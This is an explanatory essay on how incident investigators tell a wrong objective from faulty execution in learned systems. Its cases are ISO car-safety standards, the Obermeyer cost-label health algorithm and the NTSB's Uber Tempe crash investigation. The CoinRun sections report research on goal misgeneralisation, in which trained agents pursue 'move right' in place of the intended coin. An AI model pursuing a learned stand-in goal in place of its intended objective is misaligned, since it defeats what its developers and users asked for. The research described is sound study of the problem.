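# Can incident investigators tell a wrong objective from faulty execution in learned systems?

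## What separates a wrong objective from faulty execution

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data, such as driver-assistance software, a hospital risk score or a chatbot. When such a system causes harm, somebody usually investigates: a safety board, a regulator, outside researchers, or the developer, whose written account of what went wrong and why is called a postmortem. Most investigators eventually have to choose between two explanations. Either the system did what people asked and they had asked for the wrong thing, or they had asked for the right thing and the system did something else.

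A *specification* is any statement of what a system should do, from a requirements document to a sentence a user types into a chatbot. In a *specification failure*, the system did what a given specification called for, but that specification was wrong or incomplete. In an *execution failure*, the specification was right but the system departed from it. Investigators have had to choose between these two diagnoses in cases as different as the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and the flattering version of the language model GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

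The contrast is clearest in conventional software. Suppose a hospital program calculates a drug dose from a patient's weight. In one version, the requirements document gives the dose as 10 milligrams per kilogram when the correct figure is 1, and the programmer implements it as written. In another, the document is right, but the code treats a weight in pounds as if it were in kilograms. Both programs overdose patients, but testing against the document catches only the units error, because the first program meets its requirements. Fixing the units error requires changing only the code, while fixing the wrong figure requires correcting the document and checking everything else built from it.

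American product liability law draws a similar line. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of case law by the American Law Institute that many state courts follow, separates manufacturing defects from design defects. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, and the maker is liable for the resulting harm however careful it was. A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. So someone hurt by one badly cast brake part need only show that the part departed from its design, while someone hurt by brakes that are too weak on every car of the model has to argue about what a better design would have been. Software is hard to classify this way because a coding slip departs from what the designers intended,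 like a manufacturing defect, but appears in every copy of the program, like a design defect.

### Two standards for cars

Car engineering covers these two kinds of failure in separate documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The older, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018), addresses hazards from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a bug that defeats a safety mechanism. The standard is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe and that danger comes from deviating from it.

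A car's camera system can miss a cyclist in low sun even when it has no broken part and no bug. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards of this sort. It defines a *functional insufficiency* as either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when particular conditions on the road trigger it. ISO's example is an adaptive cruise control whose incomplete requirement for following distance lets the car follow too closely. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability with the same effect, such as an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. ISO adds that these factors matter particularly for functions that use machine learning.

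The division between ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 therefore doesn't match the division between specification and execution failures. A sensor with too short a range is an execution problem if the specification required a longer one, yet it falls under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. ISO's definition of *intended behaviour* also complicates the distinction, because it includes whatever the developer considers nominal given the inherent limits of the components. By that definition, a car that misses something its camera could never have resolved is arguably behaving as intended. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, which ISO 26262 covers, but it separates the two because they need different countermeasures.

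ISO's account of where insufficiencies of specification occur is more useful to an investigator. They can occur in the specification of the whole vehicle's function and in the implementation of its electrical and electronic elements. A note to the definition explains that the second kind can occur because engineers derive requirements for the parts from the specification of the whole. Many organisations would not call those derived requirements "the specification", but ISO counts gaps in them as insufficiencies of specification.

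Suppose the vehicle-level requirement is to keep a safe distance from whatever is ahead. To meet it, one team requires the radar module to report vehicles within 80 metres, and a supplier builds a module that does so flawlessly. At motorway speed 80 metres is too short, and the car hits a stationary lorry. The supplier's engineers see a specification failure, because their part met its requirement. Someone who reads only the vehicle-level requirement sees an execution failure, because the car did not keep a safe distance. Both are right, because choosing 80 metres was a step in implementing the vehicle's requirement and also a step in specifying the radar. Which failure occurred therefore depends on the level being considered. The standard's wording may change, since ISO marked it for revision in October 2025, but the levels will still be nested because that is how engineers build things.

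### The layers in a learned system

The radar has a written requirement at every level down to the part. A learned system does not, because at some point the developer stops writing rules and lets training produce the behaviour. An investigator may then find up to four statements of what the system should do, plus a fifth thing that nobody stated:

- The intention: what the people responsible wanted, much of which they may never have written down.
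- The written rules: requirements documents, company policies, traffic law.
- The training signal: the rewards, labels or examples by which the developer adjusts the model during training.
- The instructions in use: for a language model, the request that a user types and the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model before any user speaks.
- What the model learned: the pattern of behaviour that training left behind, which people can only infer from outputs or from examining the model's insides.

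These can conflict. Suppose a company allows refunds for 30 days, but the developer of its customer-service chatbot trained it by rewarding replies that customers rated highly, and customers rate refunds highly. The chatbot promises a refund on day 60. This is an execution failure if the standard is the policy. If the standard is the training signal, the chatbot did what earned it reward, and the fault lies in the signal because it left the policy out. As with the radar, the verdict depends on which layer the investigator takes as the standard, and here the repair does too. A clearer sentence in the system prompt might help, but the tendency to grant refunds came from training and may well persist.

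### A right reward and a wrong aim: CoinRun

One failure in this stack, *goal misgeneralisation*, has no good counterpart in the drug-dose program. It occurs when the training signal was right but the model learned a different aim that fitted the training cases equally well. The standard demonstration is a small, old experiment with a video game.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, CoinRun, to measure how well game-playing programs cope with levels they have not met before. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. The programs, or agents, learn by reinforcement learning, which means that they try actions and training adjusts them towards whatever earns reward. The coin is the only source of reward, and the paper describes the goal as collecting "the single coin that lies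 at the end of the level".

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to collect a coin that was always against the right-hand wall of a game level, then tested them on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agents still jumped and dodged competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened across repeated training runs from different random starting points. The researchers distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which an agent dies or gets stuck.

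An agent that simply runs right will hit some coins by accident, which makes the raw score misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the misplaced coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent, included to measure how often coins are collected in passing, got 55.50%. Without that baseline, the trained agent would look like a moderately skilled coin-seeker. *CoinRun* plausibly attributes the remaining 3.63 points to the trained agent's being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar check by counting how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than that baseline predicted, so they may have been slightly drawn to it.

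Small changes to the training levels reduced the problem without any change to the reward. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to pursue it anywhere.

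Langosco and colleagues also tried to say exactly what it means for an agent to have an aim. Call the path that an agent takes through a level τ. One can ask how probable τ is if the agent is pursuing some reward function R, and average over all candidate reward functions, weighting each by how plausible it was beforehand:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summing over R.

One can also assume the program is a "device", a rule for acting that optimises nothing, and average the probability of τ over devices in the same way to get p_device(τ). Goal misgeneralisation has then occurred if the agent earns little reward in the new environment while, on average, p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ). The same method gives a probability for each candidate aim after observing the agent: η(R | τ) is proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R). The researchers calculated these quantities explicitly in a gridworld, which is far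 simpler than CoinRun. For CoinRun they proposed a likely aim, "move right", and tested it against "move to the tall wall", which fitted the agents' ordinary behaviour just as well. Further experiments favoured "move right", but the agent did not have a single aim throughout its network. The part that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

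By the definitions above, the CoinRun agent is an execution failure, since the reward was right and the agent departed from it. Shah and colleagues take this view in the subtitle of their paper, *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*. There is also a decent case for calling it a wrong specification. The people who chose the training levels put the coin in the same place every time, and they gave the agent those levels just as they gave it the reward. The 2018 description of the goal, which places the coin "at the end of the level", also fits an agent that heads for the end. Changing the levels worked, and that looks like completing a specification. The separate name "goal misgeneralization" still seems worth keeping, because an investigator who files the case as faulty execution will look for a lapse in competence and find none, while one who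 files it as a wrong specification may rewrite a reward that was fine.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

The problem with "move right" and "move to the wall" is an instance of a more general one in philosophy. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagined someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. This person's answers all fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", a function that agrees with addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The past answers can't show which function the person was following. Kripke argued that using a machine to do the sums doesn't solve the problem, because a real machine gives only finitely many answers and can break down. Whether a strange answer is a breakdown or the correct output of a strange program depends on what the designer meant the machine to compute, which the physical machine alone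 does not determine.

In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) consider a program that its author meant to compute x × y but that, through a slip, computes x + y. They hold that the program does not malfunction, because it computes x + y correctly, as does every other copy. A screwdriver can be defective by comparison with normal screwdrivers of the same make, but a faulty copy of a program has no normal copy to compare it with, because all copies inherit the same design. If a memory chip corrupts an instruction, the chip is at fault. If the compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions, corrupts it, the compiler is at fault. The remaining errors are design errors, for which they hold only the designer responsible. One of their cases is a 2008 update to the online game EVE Online. The update used a file with the same name as one that Windows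 needed in order to start. Several thousand computers would not boot, although every copy of the update ran as it was coded.

They allow only one sense in which a program can go wrong as a type, which is by producing a harmful side effect that some comparable program avoids while doing the same job. An oven that scorches the kitchen floor goes wrong in this sense, because other ovens cook without scorching it. A petrol car that pollutes does not go wrong in this sense until clean cars are available at similar cost and convenience. This is close to the legal test of a reasonable alternative design, and under both, the verdict on an unchanged product can change when a better one appears.

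The philosophers de Haas and Houkes (2025) object in *Can't Software Malfunction?* that the argument assumes a software engineer has complete control over what the machine does and that a piece of software is a self-contained unit. They argue that neither assumption fits current practice. Programs are too complex for any technique to locate every fault reliably, and many people and tools stand between the writing of code and its running, so performance can worsen without any hardware failure or design error. In their summary on the site Understanding Software (2025), they conclude that questions of what failed and why generally have no single clear answer. Their objection looks even stronger for learned systems, where nobody writes the numbers that determine the behaviour.

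Designers usually leave records, though, and these make Kripke's puzzle much less of a problem for an investigator. If a requirements document calls for multiplication and the code has a plus sign, the code departs from the requirement, whether or not one calls that a "malfunction". Floridi and colleagues would not deny this, since they separate the specification from the function chosen to satisfy it, the algorithm, and the program text, and say an error can enter at each step. They disagree with ordinary usage about what to call the error, but an investigator mostly needs to know where it is.

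Records help less when they don't cover the case being investigated. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials, leaving out runs where the route to the gem passed through the line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation *if* the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems. The training reward is consistent with either colour or shape as the target, and a designer who never considered the question has no intention to report. Records are also limited in learned systems because the code for a reward shows what training encouraged, which may differ from what the model learned. The reward code in CoinRun was clear, but no one could have told from it that the agent had learned to move right. To find that out,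 the researchers had to change the environment and observe the agent again.

### A counterfactual rerun: cost in place of need

In this report, a *counterfactual rerun* means repeating an event or a training run with one part changed to see whether the harm disappears. The CoinRun researchers changed the levels and kept the reward. In the best-known case of the reverse, which concerns real patients, researchers kept the data and changed the training signal.

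American health systems run care management programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. Places are scarce, so many systems use a commercial algorithm to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score entered the programme's list automatically. Black patients at that threshold were sicker than White patients with the same score, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8.

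From the outside, this could have been either failure. The model might have been trained to predict medical need and done it badly for Black patients, or it might have been trained to predict something else. Obermeyer and colleagues could tell which because they had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, which is unusual for outside researchers. The algorithm was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and by that measure it performed well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995; in the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

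Spending did not match need because of how the health system treats people. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year, probably in part because of barriers to getting care, discrimination and mistrust of doctors. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. The algorithm's inputs did not include race, so removing race could not have corrected this bias.

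In one of the study's calculations, the researchers started with the original scores and replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This measures the size of the harm, but the swaps relied on knowing who was in fact ill, and the result does not by itself identify the cause.

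In the second calculation, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, the quantity that the model learns to predict. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and a third predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. They trained on two thirds of the data and tested on the rest. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions. These two figures should be compared with each other rather than with the original product's 17.7%, because the two new models differ only in their label. The patients in the health model's top 3% accounted for modestly less of the total cost, 12.1% against 16.5% for those in the cost model's top 3%.

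The study also looked at whether doctors corrected for the label. Patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their own doctors for a decision, and 19.2% of those who joined the programme were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with the same score had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores had been chosen. The doctors' judgement therefore corrected a little of the problem, but much less than a different label would have.

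This attribution is about as clear as they get in a learned system, but it still depends on a choice of standard. The rerun shows that the label made the difference, not that the label was wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice of cost reasonable, since the programmes exist partly to save money and the whole industry used the same label. A buyer who wanted only to find expensive patients got what it asked for. This is a specification failure because the algorithm's stated goal was to identify people with complex health needs. The cost-saving defence is also weaker than it looks, because avoidable cost would have been a better target even for saving money. These programmes save money chiefly by preventing medical crises, and they raise spending on primary care and help at home.

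Since 2019 the case has become a standard example of *label bias*, the gap between the quantity a model learns to predict and the one people care about. In 2020 the US Congress asked a federal agency to review health-care algorithms that use race or ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. A search limited to algorithms with race among their inputs would have missed this one. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examined how the choice of inputs, as well as the label, affects which patients a risk score selects. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* concludes that a conventional validity check would have approved the model, because cost is a reliable, well-measured quantity and the model predicted it properly.

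Newer work tries to catch the wrong label before a model reaches patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a metric called AEquity on the health-care cost data, using 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. The researchers scored the same three kinds of label, total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions, and report that this sample was enough to find the least biased one. The metric can only rank labels that somebody has already collected, so someone would first have had to think of recording illness as well as cost.

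## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo XC90 hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was using the car to test its own *automated driving system*, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task under stated conditions. The operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down until about a second before the impact.

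The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. Its final report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its *Vehicle Automation Report*, in the public docket of evidence, gives more of the technical background. Uber gave investigators its logs and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. Few investigators of learned systems get this much evidence, but the NTSB still depended on Uber to explain its own software, and an Uber manager was part of the group that studied it.

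### The last 5.6 seconds

The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software then gave each object one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle, or "other" for anything unknown. The label usually determined the object's goal. For example, the software gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It predicted the object's path by combining this goal with the object's earlier positions, called its *tracking history*. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the car changed its plan.

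Three details of this design mattered in Tempe. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using that object's tracking history. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as standing still. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk. It might still predict that the pedestrian would cross the road, based on their observed movement, but only if the label stayed "pedestrian".

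Herzberg was about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. This table condenses the NTSB's timeline of how the software labelled her and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
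| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

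Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but none of these predictions showed her crossing it. Each time the software changed her label, it treated her as a new object with no history, and usually as a stationary one. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build up some history, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there normally would.

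At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a *jerk* (the rate of change in braking) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency the software delayed braking for one second, which Uber called *action suppression*. This gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began.

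When the second ended, the car was 0.2 seconds from Herzberg. The software would have braked if braking within the limits could still have prevented the collision. It could not, so the design called for an audible alert and a gradual slowdown, and the software did not brake as hard as it could to soften the impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The car had slowed by a few miles an hour before the alert, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

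### What malfunctioned and what worked as designed

The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and the NTSB found no mechanical defect in the car that could have affected its performance. The radar detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, and the system tracked something at her position until the impact. In the vocabulary of ISO 21448, this was a functional insufficiency, not a malfunction. The absence of fault reports is fairly weak evidence on its own, though, because software can report that a sensor has stopped working or that data recording has failed, but it cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct one.

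The unstable labels are the clearest execution failure. The software had a category for pedestrians but never put Herzberg, who was one, in it. These labels came from the learned part of the system. *What's my role?* (2024), an analysis of who was responsible for what in the crash, reports that machine-learned components classified the objects and predicted their paths.

The NTSB gives two explanations for the software's failure to identify Herzberg as a pedestrian, and they don't quite agree. In its account of the facts, the software never labelled her a pedestrian, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalking. In its analysis, the software could identify pedestrians but could not assign them the goal of jaywalking, and it mislabelled her because identifying objects is hard for any such system. On the first explanation, the wrong label was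 partly due to a gap in the specification. The training data might help to decide between the two explanations, but the NTSB's published account of the software covers only the classifier's outputs, not the examples Uber trained it on. If hardly any of those examples showed someone walking a bicycle across an open road at night, one could argue that the specification was incomplete in the same way as in CoinRun, where the training levels always had the coin in one place.

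Discarding the tracking history was a specification failure. The software did this as designed every time the label changed, and the rule was a bad one because a person doesn't stop moving when a classifier changes its output. The missing goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks was also a specification failure. Uber knew that people cross roads in the middle of a block. It trained its operators for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The test fleet had also driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber therefore intended the car and operator together to handle someone like Herzberg, but it didn't design the software to do so.

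The design gap and the unstable labels did harm in combination. If the classifier had settled on "pedestrian", the software might have predicted from her movement that she would cross the road, even without a jaywalking goal. The changing labels would also have mattered less if the software had kept her tracking history, because a series of positions moving steadily towards the car's lane is informative whatever the object is. It would be misleading to assign half the blame to the specification and half to the execution, because each fault made the other dangerous and fixing either might have been enough to prevent the crash.

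Engineers on a system-safety mailing list made similar criticisms when details of the investigation reached the press. Ladkin (2019), in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, argued that a decent hazard identification process, in which engineers list in advance what could go wrong, would have caught both the treatment of pedestrians away from crossings and the loss of history. Without that history, Ladkin pointed out, the software could not apply the simple rule that any object on a collision course is a danger. Driscoll (2019), writing under the same title, asked why avoiding a collision should depend on detailed labels at all, since for now a car mostly needs to separate things it must not hit from things like blown snow and plastic bags. Driscoll's argument goes a bit far, because a label does help to predict what a cyclist or a parked van will do next, but it is a good argument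 against letting a change of label erase what the sensors have already measured.

The emergency braking rules also worked as designed, and whether they were wrong is more debatable. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. Ladkin considered this partly reasonable, since a car that brakes hard where no human driver would is likely to be hit from behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB does not connect those crashes with false alarms. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression could be reasonable in a system still under development. It was more critical of combining suppression with the rule against braking to soften a crash, and it concluded that this part of the design had made testing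 on public roads riskier.

### Could the car have stopped?

The logged figures let us check how much the braking rules mattered. The calculation below is this reference's own, not the NTSB's, but it uses the speeds and limits from the NTSB's reports. It assumes that the car brakes in a straight line.

At 3.9 seconds before impact the car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of collision and moving at 44.8 mph, or 20.0 m/s. Let *v* be the speed, *a* the limit on deceleration (7 m/s²) and *j* the limit on jerk (5 m/s³). Braking takes *t* = *a*/*j* = 1.4 seconds to build up to full permitted strength, and then stays there until the car stops. The stopping distance is

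d = (v·t − j·t³/6) + (v − j·t²/2)² / 2a.

The first bracket is the distance covered while the braking builds up, about 25.7 metres. By then the car has slowed to 15.1 m/s and needs another 16.3 metres to stop. The total is about 42 metres, which leaves 32 metres to spare.

At 20 m/s the car covers those 32 metres in 1.6 seconds, so it could have started braking as late as about 2.3 seconds before impact and still stopped short of Herzberg. Braking that early would not have counted as an emergency under Uber's definition, so action suppression would not have begun. The car only needed a correct prediction of her path at some point in those 1.6 seconds. During that time, the software switched her label between "vehicle" and "other", then settled on "bicycle".

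At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and, judging by the logged speeds, was about 22 metres from the point of impact. It needed about 40 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits. The brakes would have taken about 25 metres just to build up to the maximum strength Uber allowed, so the car would have reached Herzberg before then.

The one-second pause probably made little difference to whether the pedestrian survived. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, as hard as its limits permitted, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash. The jerk limit made more difference. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, and the same deceleration ceiling of 7 m/s², braking from the same moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. A pedestrian is much more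 likely to survive being hit at that speed, so the braking rules mattered, but mainly as a last defence after the prediction had failed.

### Why the formal finding names the operator

The NTSB ends an investigation by naming a *probable cause*, its formal finding on why the accident happened, and any contributing factors. In Tempe, it found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It named three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk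 while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The labels and the tracking history appear in the body of the report but not in this statement. One of the report's 19 findings is that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the software's limitations, including its inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. That wording shows that the NTSB treated the driving system as an unfinished product that was bound to make mistakes, and reasoned that the danger to the public depended on the safeguards against them. Uber had relied mainly on the operator to catch the system's mistakes, so investigators asked why she had failed to catch this one and why there was no other safeguard.

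The evidence against the operator was strong. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that operators used to record events, but its log showed no interaction at that time. A streaming service's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

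If the operator is considered as one part of a larger system, her conduct was another execution failure. Uber banned phones and required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel, and she broke these rules. But the NTSB also cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. A safety plan that depends on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving is therefore poorly specified. Uber had increased that dependence about five months before the crash by removing the second employee from each car. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the video, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule in the preceding year. It had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could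 interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands.

Asking what would have prevented the crash doesn't single out the operator as its cause. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter on investigating failures in high-technology systems, presents counterfactual reasoning as a way to separate causes from circumstances. In Tempe, too many conditions pass that test, since Herzberg would probably have lived if the operator had been watching the road, if the software had kept her tracking history, or if Volvo's braking had been on. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) shows how the companies involved used similar arguments. Volvo argued that its collision avoidance system would have prevented the crash if Uber had not turned it off, and Velodyne, which made the lidar, pointed out that its device could detect a pedestrian but did not decide when to brake. Both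 claims may well be true, but they don't settle which of the many necessary conditions should be called the cause.

The NTSB's choice makes more sense given the agency's job, which is to recommend improvements. It does not assign fault or legal liability, and the law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. It made six recommendations in this case, and the only one addressed to Uber was to finish setting up a safety management system. The other five asked federal and state bodies to scrutinise the testing of automated vehicles more closely, or to encourage others to do so. Advice of that sort applies to every developer, whereas advice about tracking history would have applied only to a version of Uber's software that the company had already changed.

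The approach still has a drawback, because people who read only the probable cause will learn that the operator was distracted by her phone, but not that the software had no goal to assign to a person crossing mid-block. It also requires an operator to name, and the car in the Cruise crash in San Francisco five years later had nobody at the wheel. Uber's liability also never went to trial, because prosecutors said in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and it settled with Herzberg's family out of court. *What's my role?* calls the settlement a missed opportunity to test who bears civil liability for such systems.

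### Is looking for one faulty part a mistake?

Some safety researchers would reject any attempt to trace the crash to faulty parts. Leveson (2004), an aeronautics professor at MIT, observed that most accident models describe a chain of events, which works well when a physical component breaks. Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook* that software and automation can also cause accidents through unsafe interactions between components, even if no component has failed. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2024) therefore urges engineers to focus less on making each part reliable and more on enforcing limits on what the whole system may do.

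Leveson's method for investigating accidents is CAST, or Causal Analysis using Systems Theory. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, the investigator first names the hazard and the safety constraint that should have prevented it. The investigator then examines the physical process, the people or systems that controlled it directly, and the managers, companies and regulators above them. For each controller at every level, the investigator records its responsibilities, its unsafe actions, its mistaken beliefs about the situation, and the circumstances that made those actions seem sensible.

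The worked example in the notes is a 2006 airliner crash in Lexington, Kentucky. The notes list "None" under failures of the aircraft. It took off from a runway that was too short for it because the pilots thought they were on another runway. Their airport chart did not match the route they had to taxi during construction work, the airline had not passed on the local notice about the change, and a single controller was doing two jobs. An investigation that stopped at pilot error would have left these problems in place for the next crew. The notes call the temptation to stop there "root cause seduction" and treat human error as a symptom of a system that needs redesigning.

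Investigators have since used CAST on subjects including the Boeing 737 Max and the 2008 financial crisis, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which proposes it for serious incidents involving the most advanced AI models. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton (2019) applied CAST and seven other methods to the Tempe crash for a British project on road collision investigation. Using CAST, Stanton found failures at every level. There were no international standards for safe vehicle automation and no state or federal rules for testing it. Volvo had not prevented Uber from disabling its safety system, and the city had built a brick path on the central reservation that looked like part of a crossing.

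Stanton preferred another method, AcciMap, which draws the decisions and events at each level of a system and links them with arrows. Three experts who compared the eight methods rated AcciMap easier to use than CAST and found that only AcciMap covered six of the seven principles of how collisions come about. Stanton's recommendations from it range from new international standards to locking phones in the glovebox. The study also shows a weakness of this broad view. It came out before the NTSB had published its timeline, when only a short preliminary report was available, and it includes the software's misclassification of Herzberg but not the discarded history or the missing goal. None of its recommendations would have fixed either one directly. An investigator who maps every level of a system still needs the logs to find out what went wrong inside the software.

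A practical reply to Leveson is also that someone must still choose what to change. After an investigation has identified causes at eight levels, an engineer at Uber has to decide whether to retrain the classifier, rewrite the prediction rules or raise the braking limits, which are different jobs. Leveson's own framework helps with that choice. In Stanton's summary, it distinguishes a control process whose design does not enforce a safety constraint from a control action that is badly carried out. Those are close to specification and execution failures, applied to one component at a time. Leveson's criticism therefore seems right as a warning against a single verdict on the whole crash, but investigators can still ask whether each component had the wrong objective or carried it out badly.

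### What Uber changed, and what the reruns showed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed most of the rules described above. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Uber removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³ and allowed emergency braking to make a crash less severe. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking could stay on. It also put a second employee back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the employee in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

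Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed action suppression. This is some evidence that the suppression had been unnecessary at speeds up to 25 mph, but the Tempe car had been driving at almost twice that speed.

The NTSB also asked whether the changes would have made a difference in Tempe. To find out, Uber used *replay of logged data*, a method now common in the field, in which engineers feed the recorded sensor data from an event into different software and compare what it does. Uber ran the crash data through a version of its software from September 2018. It reported that the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at a distance of about 88 metres, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. Uber said this version would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and avoided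 her.

Replay is limited because a recording contains only what the sensors picked up on the path the car actually took. Once the new software brakes, the simulated car is no longer where the real one was, so a simulation has to supply the rest. That is a minor problem here, because the decisive steps came before the two paths had time to diverge. It matters more that Uber ran the test itself and had a strong interest in the result.

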